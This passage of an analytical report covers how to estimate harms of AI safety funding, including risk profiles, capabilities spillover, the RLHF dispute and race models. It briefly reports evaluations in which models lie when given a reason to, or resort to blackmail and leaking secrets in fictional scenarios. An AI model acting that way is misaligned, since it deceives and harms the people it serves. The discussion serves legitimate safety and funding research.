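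One developer suggested offering several sets of defaults to reflect different views. This would suit the backfire parameters especially well, because a single middling value hides the disagreement about whether some AI safety work helps at all. Someone who thinks good and bad effects are equally likely and equally large gets an expected effect of zero, and users couldn't tell from the default settings that this kind of view is common.

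### How the 2026 model handles harm

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. One of these is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which supports AI safety work. The others cover biosecurity, nuclear weapons, global health, lead exposure and animal welfare. Rethink Priorities also released Donor Compass, a quiz that runs a version of the fund's model with the user's values and suggests how to divide a donation.

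The modellers first simulate what each fund achieves, using thousands to millions of runs. They then summarise the results in a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years, and a risk profile is a rule for turning a spread of possible outcomes into one number. Each cell shows how much good the fund does in that period under that rule. For a single kind of benefit, such as years of human life, Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the formula

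score = moral weight × sum over periods of (value in the period × weight of the period)

Harm enters the final score through cell values, which can be negative. Users no longer enter a probability of a good effect or a relative harm. A donor who thinks half of all AI advocacy backfires can choose a more cautious risk profile, but that profile will also apply to malaria nets. The model has a multiplier for each fund, meant to reflect how AI might change the fund's effectiveness. A donor could use it to mark down the AI fund, but this would act as a flat discount and could never turn a positive score negative.

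For the catastrophic-risk funds, the modellers assume that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that risk will fall if it survives. Rethink Priorities explained in answers to questions about the launch that a grant which changes the risk now, even temporarily, changes the chance of reaching every later year, so a short-lived backfire lowers the expected value of the entire future. A very risk-averse donor might avoid some of these funds because they have too high a chance of raising the risk of extinction, even if the donor gives effects beyond 500 years a weight of only 1%.

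### How the risk profiles weigh harm

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the profiles. Four of them treat the same chance of backfire differently when applied to the large AI project from the 2023 tool, again with 100 basis points for a success.

| Profile | Rule | Score, as a reduction in risk (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Takes the plain average | 1.65 |
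| Downside Critical | Multiplies harms by five | 0.68 |
| Upside Skeptical | Gives less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile, and none above the 99.9th | −0.20 |
| Combined | Does both | −1.2 |

Multiplying harms by five has the same effect as multiplying the relative harm by five, so under Downside Critical the break-even relative harm falls from 2.33 to 0.47. The default of 0.3 is still below that, so the score stays positive.

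The result for Upside Skeptical is more surprising, because this profile has no special rule for harm. The project succeeds in only 1.89% of cases, so its successes all lie above the 97.5th percentile of outcomes, and the profile removes about 97% of the benefit. Backfires are even rarer, but they lie at the bottom of the distribution, where every outcome keeps its full weight. Any project that rarely succeeds and sometimes backfires is likely to get a negative score under this rule, even if it does far more good than harm on average. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the 97.5% threshold as a judgement call and acknowledges that another threshold would have given different results.

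The grid also includes several versions of weighted linear utility. In this method, the weight on a benefit falls from one towards zero as the benefit grows, while the weight on a harm rises from one towards two as the harm grows. When the stakes include all future generations, both weights can come close to their limits, so a small chance of backfire can outweigh a much larger chance of success.

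### What the scores imply about the AI fund

The Donor Compass walkthrough gives scores for a donor who cares only about humans and assigns a weight of 0.1 to effects beyond 500 years. It uses data from March 2026.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
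| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |

All three catastrophic-risk funds turn negative, while GiveWell's score barely changes. Rethink Priorities says this happens because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but that can't be the whole explanation. The large AI project in the previous example also turns negative, even though its most likely outcome is no effect. The AI fund's negative score is also large, about 25 times the size of its positive one.

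The two scores give a rough estimate of the harm the model attributes to the AI fund. Upside Skeptical removes part of the benefit at the top of the distribution and divides what remains by the average weight, which is about 0.978 under the published formula. In units of 10³⁰, what remains is 0.978 × −27.1 = −26.5. The neutral score of 1.1 includes both parts, so the removed benefit must be 1.1 + 26.5 = 27.6. The AI fund's positive score is therefore the small difference between a very large expected benefit and an expected harm almost as large.

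Harm thus cancels at least 96% of the AI fund's expected benefit, compared with 13% under the 2023 defaults. The same calculation for the biosecurity fund gives a minimum of about 4%. These are minimums because the part that remains may include further harms that offset some of the benefits. If the AI fund's harms were 4% larger, its neutral score would be zero. The AI fund ranks behind the other two because of its estimated harm. Without any harms, it would score at least 2.76 × 10³¹, more than twice the biosecurity fund's actual score.

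This calculation assumes that both scores come from the same simulations. Even if they do, a small difference between two huge numbers can depend on a few extreme runs, so the neutral score deserves little confidence. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of its allocation, because that division depends on very uncertain estimates of the risk from each area.

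How much the harm matters also depends on how the model combines worldviews, its term for sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Suppose a donor gives the neutral view a 20% chance of being right and the Upside Skeptical view 80%. One method divides the money among the views and allocates each share according to that view. None of the sceptical view's share then goes to the AI fund, but another view's share still can. A different method averages the scores first, which gives the AI fund 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.8 × 27.1 = −21.5, in units of 10³⁰. The biosecurity fund's score is still positive, at 1.8. Under the averaging method, the AI fund's score turns negative once the donor gives the sceptical view more than about a 4% chance of being right, compared with about 96% for the biosecurity fund.

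Attitudes to risk also help explain why discounting the funds outside AI more heavily would move little money to AI, a result that puzzled a commenter on the launch. The model discounted those funds by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI ends or transforms the world before their work pays off. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities had settled on 40% after informally asking several people, some of them at AI laboratories. He reported that raising it to 90% would not send much more money to AI, and he put this down to several interacting causes, including that only donors with a certain attitude to risk will take long shots. Under a worldview that gives the AI fund a negative score, the other funds remain the better choice however far their scores fall, as long as they stay above zero.

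### Harms that the 2026 model can't separate

The model has an input for cluelessness, the possibility that best guesses about whether a fund does good or harm are arbitrary. In the May version, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, ignored everything beyond 100 years for this reason. In the current version, each worldview has a cluelessness factor between zero and one for each period, and a factor of zero leaves the period out. The factor scales harm and benefit by the same proportion, so it can represent having no idea whether a fund helps but cannot represent a suspicion that it does harm. Setting it to zero for the period beyond 500 years would remove almost all of the AI fund's estimated harm and benefit.

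Most inputs are point estimates, according to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, and the team plans to replace more of them with distributions. This seems at odds with the simulated outcomes for each fund. Probably the fund estimates are distributions, while inputs such as the moral weights and the AI multiplier are single numbers. Whether the chance of backfire is a distribution or a single number matters for representing harm, because a single number is enough to calculate the average but hides how unsure the modellers are about a figure that can reverse the sign of the result.

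The model also leaves out most interactions between projects. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that one bad action in policy work can damage related efforts. The team thinks this matters most for AI, where many groups try to influence the same governments. If a clumsy campaign makes legislators hostile to every other AI safety group, part of the harm is that those groups succeed less, which a model that evaluates each fund separately will miss. The model also omits flow-through effects, the indirect consequences of a project, which could include some capabilities spillover and race effects.

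The users' question about whether more money means more backfire also applies to how the model treats diminishing returns. As a fund receives more money, the model multiplies the fund's effectiveness by a factor that falls towards zero. This factor does not distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of harm.

Suppose that, after several rounds of funding, another project like the large AI project has an expected effect of 0.82 basis points, half the original 1.65. The probability of any effect may have halved, which would lower the chance of backfire from 0.81% to 0.4%. Or the probability that an effect would be good may have dropped from 70% to about 47%, which would raise the chance of backfire to 1.4%. A neutral donor has no reason to care which is true. Under Downside Critical, however, the score is 0.34 basis points in the first case and −0.91 in the second.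 The model's multiplier would halve the original score of 0.68 and give 0.34 in both cases, so a donor who had asked for extra weight on avoiding harm could keep funding work that scores below zero under their own rule.

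## Estimating capabilities spillover from safety research

Safety research usually speeds up AI by accident, and by very little. A modeller still needs a figure for it, because the benefit of a single project is often very small too. One way to get that figure is to multiply three estimates, as in the earlier causal model of the deception tests:

added risk = acceleration × share not replaceable × added risk per lost year

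The acceleration is how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the safety research, and each year of acceleration leaves one less year to prepare.

Suppose a safety technique makes AI products more useful and so brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks (0.038 years), after allowing for the chance that others would have invented it. One project is responsible for 1% of this acceleration. If each lost year adds one percentage point (100 basis points) of risk, the acceleration adds 3.8 basis points, and the project's share is about 0.04. If the project also lowers risk by 0.1 basis points by making AI systems safer, it does more good than harm. If each lost year adds three percentage points instead, the added risk triples and the project does slightly more harm than good.

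| Added risk per lost year (percentage points) | Cost of spillover (basis points) | Net reduction in risk (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2.6 (break-even) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

Because the two weeks already exclude what others would have done, the modeller shouldn't discount them again for replaceability.

The 1% should mean that the acceleration would have been 1% smaller without the project, which is different from the project's fair share of the credit. If a product needed both a safety team's training method and another team's language model, a fair split might give each team half. But the product would not have existed if either contribution had been missing, so each team was responsible for all of the acceleration the product caused.

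### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known attempt to quantify spillover is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

Paul Christiano began working on the method at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as groundwork for more ambitious ways of supervising AI systems, because they also rely on expensive human judgements and because building the simple version would help researchers learn more about how it fails. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users two months later. Some people in the safety community felt that an alignment technique seemed to have set off a commercial boom.

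In early 2023, Christiano defended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), arguing that it still mattered little to AI companies' profits because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He expected spillover from safety research in general to be a small part of total AI progress, because safety researchers were few, weren't trying to speed AI up, and worked in a field where each extra person adds less.

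Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He compared the effect of ChatGPT to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a contest between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this figure unreasonable. He replied that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

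Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had first seemed. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted this. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks overall, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought this money went more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did, which made it three to five times as harmful, and he saw a small chance that the release had made competition much fiercer.

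The percentage increase depends a good deal on the total investment assumed. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them, which would make the same $10 billion a 20% increase.

Christiano later guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

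| Estimate | Acceleration | Cost if a lost year adds one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work | a few days (here, three) | 0.8 basis points |
| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 1.9–7.7 basis points |
| Habryka, on the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 15–31 basis points |

Even the smallest of these harms is about 20 times the harm from the project in the worked case. On these assumptions, Christiano's work would therefore have needed a benefit of at least 0.8 basis points to be worthwhile. He believed that its benefits outweighed its harms, but he didn't quantify them.

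Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect came from human feedback. Habryka credited it with at least half, while Christiano gave more weight to the free chat interface and the stronger underlying model. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it was often hostile to users. Habryka took this as evidence that the alternatives to human feedback weren't good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because older models trained without human feedback didn't repeat themselves as Bing did. If so, the episode is weak evidence about how well a competent company could have done without human feedback.

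Christiano and Habryka also discussed who would have done the work instead. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, would have used human feedback or found something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, but Habryka's point applies to any estimate of replaceability. If the likely replacements are themselves part of the safety community, a funder who influences that community can't assume they would have done the work anyway.

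### Replaceability and compounding

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, arguing that researchers are too quick to assume someone else would have made their discovery. Few people work at the frontier of machine learning, so ideas that seem obvious can go unused. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, took a few years to spread beyond a small group.

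Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher made this excuse, their small accelerations would quickly add up. A model that evaluates projects one at a time can miss this. Suppose two safety teams are about to publish the same discovery and nobody else is close to making it. Each can truthfully say that the other would have published it anyway, so the model assigns no harm to either. A funder who supports both teams should evaluate them as one project.

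Conjecture's other argument was that early progress compounds, so a small push now could bring catastrophe forward by much more later. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, rejected this in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. One of the post's authors had defended it with an example: if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, and that money grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more in ten years. It will indeed be worth $12.4 billion. But suppose the whole field invests $100 billion now and also grows by 20% a year. The extra money is 2% of the total today and will still be 2% of the total in ten years. The lead in time is therefore

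lead = ln(1 + gain) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate) = ln 1.02 ÷ ln 1.2 = 0.11 years

or just under six weeks, and it stays at six weeks however long the growth continues.

Under Shah's rule, the acceleration is the estimated time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The rule is valid whenever the speed of progress depends only on how advanced the field already is, even if growth is faster than exponential. It fails if the discovery also changes the growth rate, for example by persuading large companies to enter the field.

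Compounding can still matter when others would have made the discovery later. Suppose a discovery makes AI 10% more capable, by some measure, and others would have made it six months afterwards. With exponential growth, the lead disappears after six months, because the field is then where it would have been anyway. But if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, part of the lead survives. In a simple model where the rate of progress is proportional to the square of capability, the lasting acceleration is 2.4 weeks, or 9% of the six months. So the more a modeller expects AI to improve itself, the less reassuring it is that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery.

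### The cost of a lost year

The last link has the least evidence behind it. A modeller can start by estimating how much extra preparation time would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks that catastrophe risk is 20%, and that ten more years would halve it, is assuming that each year lowers the risk by one percentage point on average. An estimate of three points a year makes sense only for someone who thinks the risk is high, because if the total risk were 5%, two extra years would be more than enough to eliminate it.

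The case for a high value is that faster development leaves less time to study each generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if systems improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use systems at any given level before stronger ones replace them. Automation could make this worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety progress is harder to measure, and that human institutions may not keep pace.

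Speeding up AI by two weeks doesn't always remove two weeks from the period when safety research is most valuable. If every future system arrives two weeks early and the gaps between them stay the same, researchers have just as long with each system as before. They lose two weeks at the start, when they had only weak systems to study. Christiano thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when systems are much closer to being dangerous, and he noted that people did little work to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. On this view, losing a week early does far less harm than losing one near the end, so the modeller should ask whether the project shifts the whole schedule or compresses its final stages.

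Christiano also worried about an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people realise it can do. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided human feedback, progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt, once people discovered what they had been missing. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If they cancelled 80%, the harm from losing a year would fall from one percentage point to 0.2, and the spillover in the worked case would fall to 0.008 basis points.

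The value can be negative, which would make spillover a benefit. An early shock like ChatGPT might alert governments and the public while AI is still fairly weak. Christiano thought it plausible that bringing this forward by a week was good on balance. Shah mentioned two other arguments people make for reaching AGI sooner: international politics may get worse, and AGI could help with other threats to human survival.

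Conjecture replied that nobody can close an overhang without advancing capabilities, because finding out what a system can do is itself progress. Another commenter on the post suggested that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early doesn't affect later progress. The second condition is hard to meet, because impressive results attract money. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to count a lost year as less harmful, but only a weak reason to count it as a benefit.

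A modeller who takes all these views seriously could assign each a probability. If a lost year has a 20% chance of lowering risk by half a point, a 50% chance of raising it by one point and a 30% chance of raising it by three, it raises risk by 1.3 points on average. The project in the worked case then lowers risk by 0.05 basis points on average, but has a 30% chance of raising it.

### How far safety and capability overlap

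All the figures so far are guesses. It is easier to measure whether more capable AI models also do better on safety tests, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, or standard tests, and combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that best captures the differences between models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

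| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | expert science questions, for research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31% |
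| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

The team considered a correlation with capability low if it was below 40%, and found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. It warned that companies could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety, which it calls "safetywashing".

It is tempting to use these correlations as estimates of spillover. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, does so in a model of a fund for alignment research. A share of the fund's money leaks into making AI more capable, and the fund succeeds only if it makes AI safe enough before the leading developer is ready to release a dangerous system. Kapelko shows that more money can't rescue the fund once the leakage share reaches

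critical share = A ÷ (A + B)

A grows with the amount of safety progress each dollar buys and with how far the leading developer still has to go. B grows with the speed-up from each leaked dollar and with the amount of safety progress still needed. If A is three times B, the critical share is 75%, and a fund with 50% leakage can still succeed but needs three times as much money as it would with no leakage. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage makes a very large fund counterproductive, because the harm grows faster than the benefit as the fund gets bigger.

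The formula is useful because it shows that a whole field's effect can have a different sign from that of its first few projects. But Kapelko sets the leakage share equal to a correlation of the kind that Ren and colleagues measured, which is a different quantity. A correlation of 80% means that capable models tend to do well on a safety test, not that 80% of the money spent on improving the test score makes AI more capable. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. More capable models are no better at resisting jailbreaks, but a company that made its chatbot resist them could sell it to banks and hospitals that had been afraid to use it.

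Capabilities spillover from alignment research may grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow AI development, since companies can't make good use of unsafe systems to automate research. If so, the most successful alignment research could also speed up development the most, and a modeller who raises a project's estimated benefit should also raise its estimated spillover.

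The correlations are more useful for estimating the benefit of safety work than its spillover. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, it will probably improve without safety researchers' help, so working on it achieves less. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers instead work on problems that larger models will still have. A high correlation is therefore a reason to reduce the estimated benefit, even if the spillover is small.

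Later studies mostly found less overlap between safety and capability than the 2024 figures might suggest, partly because they tested different things. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by asking models factual questions neutrally and then giving them a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose harmful actions, and reports a correlation of only about 10% between capability and safety.

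These numbers also depend on scoring and on the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model decides whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, scores had a 71% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 16%, down from 85% when they had tested only nine models. In another test, which checked whether models would resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was −44% on 21 models and −16% on 40, but the margin of error was wide enough that the relationship may not have changed.

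There is no single "safety" score to compare with capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common factors behind the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling requests that are harmful in context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A modeller estimating how much a project overlaps with capability therefore needs evidence on the specific property the project would improve.

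### Publishing interpretability research

Researchers can reduce spillover by limiting who learns about their results. The debate about whether to do this has centred on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. The debate was partly a response to H3, a language model design that drew on interpretability findings about how models repeat patterns from earlier in a text. Some people in AI safety saw H3 as proof that their research was making AI more powerful.

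In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the question has no general answer, because the decision depends on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing most work widely, but initially sharing work that could greatly advance capabilities with only a few trusted people and organisations. Chan did not think the H3 architecture should change anyone's mind much. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage once developers scale up simpler designs, although a few have lasted.

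Suppose that, in the worked case, keeping the results within a trusted group would cut the acceleration by three quarters, but would also reduce the benefit from 0.1 basis points to 0.06, because fewer safety researchers could build on the work. If a lost year adds one percentage point of risk, publishing openly is slightly better: it lowers risk by a net 0.06 basis points, compared with 0.05 for restricted sharing. If a lost year adds three points, open publication raises risk by about 0.02 basis points, while restricted sharing lowers it by 0.03. The two options are equal at about 1.4 points a year, so restricted sharing can be the better choice even when open publication would still reduce risk.

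A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued that researchers should withhold any result they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, but that interpretability needs no special caution because it isn't especially likely to produce one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, though written to defend the field, contains some evidence against the claim about interpretability. It attributes many fundamental improvements in AI models to long study of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. Much of that study was informal and looked little like the work that safety funders support. But the essay also urges interpretability researchers to seek methods that lead directly from analysis to better models, and if they succeed, spillover will increase.

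Modellers would have more evidence if researchers published estimates of the capabilities spillover from their own work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of dual-use risks. The proposal is motivated by the risk that better control over AI systems would also help malicious users, but the same assessment could cover spillover. Researchers know their own work best, though they also have a reason to play down its dangers.

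### Spillover through tests and trained people

Safety researchers can also speed up AI by building benchmarks. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition, because developers use it to show that their models are better than others. GPQA's creators intended it partly for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Safetywashing* criticised the use of GPQA as a safety benchmark, and two years later Wang and colleagues used it as one of their two measures of capability. Any one benchmark probably speeds up AI only slightly, because developers have plenty of other difficult tests to aim for. The effect is likely to be larger when a test is the first to measure a commercially valuable skill, and smaller when its creators keep the questions private.

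People who train in safety may go on to make AI more powerful. Christiano thought the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models was a stronger argument against his community's work than human feedback was. The Center for AI Safety's field-building model assigns a value of zero to people who move from safety to making AI more powerful, but the chain can give a rough negative value.

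Suppose ten graduates of a training programme take jobs building more powerful AI. Each speeds up AI by 0.03 days over a career, a hundredth of Christiano's rough estimate for himself, and 90% of this would have happened anyway because the company would have hired someone nearly as good. Together they bring dangerous AI forward by 0.03 days, which adds 0.008 basis points of risk if a lost year adds one percentage point. One graduate with as much influence as Christiano, and no obvious replacement, would add 0.8 basis points. Even a 1% chance that the programme produces such a person doubles its expected spillover, so an estimate based on what typical graduates do will be too low.

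## Estimating race effects and the harm from work inside AI companies

Safety projects can change how careful developers are, but the chain from acceleration to risk treats this as fixed. A developer with a better safety technique can make its next system safer, or it can release a stronger system sooner and accept the old level of danger. Its rivals then have to decide whether to keep up. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this reaction cancels the benefit of safety work and when it makes the work increase risk overall.

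### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster).

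The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it x/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

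s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

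| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With the importance of skill (µ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

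In this model, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found in a later model that states which learn about each other's capabilities may also discover that they are far apart, and compete less. So a modeller can't assume in advance whether publishing a developer's progress raises or lowers risk.

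Nobody knows µ for real AI development, so the percentages mean little. The model is more useful for working out the direction of an effect and how large one change must be to offset another.

### When better safety technology raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues left safety research out of their model, but a small change can add it. Suppose a new technique prevents a share g of the disasters that would otherwise get past a team's precautions. The chance of disaster becomes (1 − g) × (1 − s). If two fully hostile teams (µ = 1) kept s at 0.5, a technique with g = 20% would cut the risk from 50% to 40%.

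The companies will then take fewer precautions. The technique already prevents some disasters, so each precaution now prevents fewer, while winning the race is worth at least as much as before. The same trade-off now leads them to lower s to 0.25, which raises the risk to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

| Disasters the technique prevents (g) | Safety level the teams choose (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
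| 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0 | 30% |

The technique does harm until the teams have no precautions left to drop, and it makes the world safer only once it prevents more than half of all disasters. With five teams, which are more reckless to begin with, the threshold is only 20%.

Research that reduces how much precautions slow a team down has a different effect. If a team could be just as careful while losing a sixth less speed, that would be equivalent to raising µ from 1 to 1.2, and the risk with two teams would fall from 50% to 40%. A funder who worries about races should therefore prefer work that lets careful developers move faster, even though it looks more like capabilities spillover than work that makes careless developers a little safer.

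Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar reversal in a more detailed model. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race, but also makes a disaster that hurts both states more likely. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, so a state can benefit from waiting. The model assumes that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

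In one of their examples enmity is low (0.3), the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. A cautious deployment by the leader carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the powerful version carries a risk below about 17%, both states deploy it at once. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Solving the model with these settings gives the chance that the race ends in disaster at some point:

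| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 18% | 9% |
| 15% | 16% |

Safety research that cut the danger of the powerful version from 25% to 15% would quadruple the overall risk, because states that had been waiting would deploy it. When enmity is high, states are already deploying their most powerful technology, so making it safer is more likely to help.

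The team therefore suggests that researchers could hold back a partial safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the reaction, or work on the safety of weaker systems so that states choose those instead. Its example is autonomous weapons, which major powers have been reluctant to field without a human in control. A modest improvement in reliability could end that reluctance even though the weapons would still make terrible mistakes.

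These results concern hypothetical states, which the model assumes settle on the safest pattern of behaviour available to them. AI companies also have to worry about customers and courts. However, the reversal persists even in a version of the model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

### Risk compensation as a parameter

A cost-effectiveness model can represent this reaction with one number, k, the share of a safety gain that developers spend on speed:

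actual reduction in risk = reduction if nobody reacts × (1 − k)

Suppose a monitoring tool would lower catastrophe risk by four basis points if developers changed nothing else.

| Share spent on speed (k) | Actual reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 basis points |
| 40% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 150% | −2 |

If developers take on new risk equal to 40% of the risk the tool removed, they add back 1.6 basis points, and 60% of the benefit remains. Above 100%, the tool increases risk overall.

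k can exceed 100%, as it does in two earlier examples. In the race between two hostile teams, the 20% technique should have lowered the risk by ten percentage points but raised it by ten, so k was 200%. In the example of research that halves the danger of a release but triples the chance of one, k is also 200%, because the risk should have fallen from 2% to 1% but rose to 3%.

The parameter fails when developers aren't yet using the dangerous system. In the Stafford example with a 25% risk, nobody deploys the powerful version, so making it safer has no benefit if behaviour stays the same. If the safety improvement leads someone to deploy it, the resulting harm can't be expressed as a percentage of that zero benefit. A modeller who expects a safety advance to trigger a release should model the probability of release directly.

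Since k is uncertain, a modeller might give it a 50% chance of being 20%, a 35% chance of being 60% and a 15% chance of being 180%. The mean is 58%, so the tool lowers risk by about 1.7 basis points on average but has a 15% chance of raising it. The equivalent values for the separate backfire parameters are an 85% probability of a good effect and a relative harm of about 1.3.

Extra speed can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, which belongs in the estimate of capabilities spillover. To avoid counting the same harm twice, the modeller can use k for how dangerous the released systems are and spillover for the lost preparation time.

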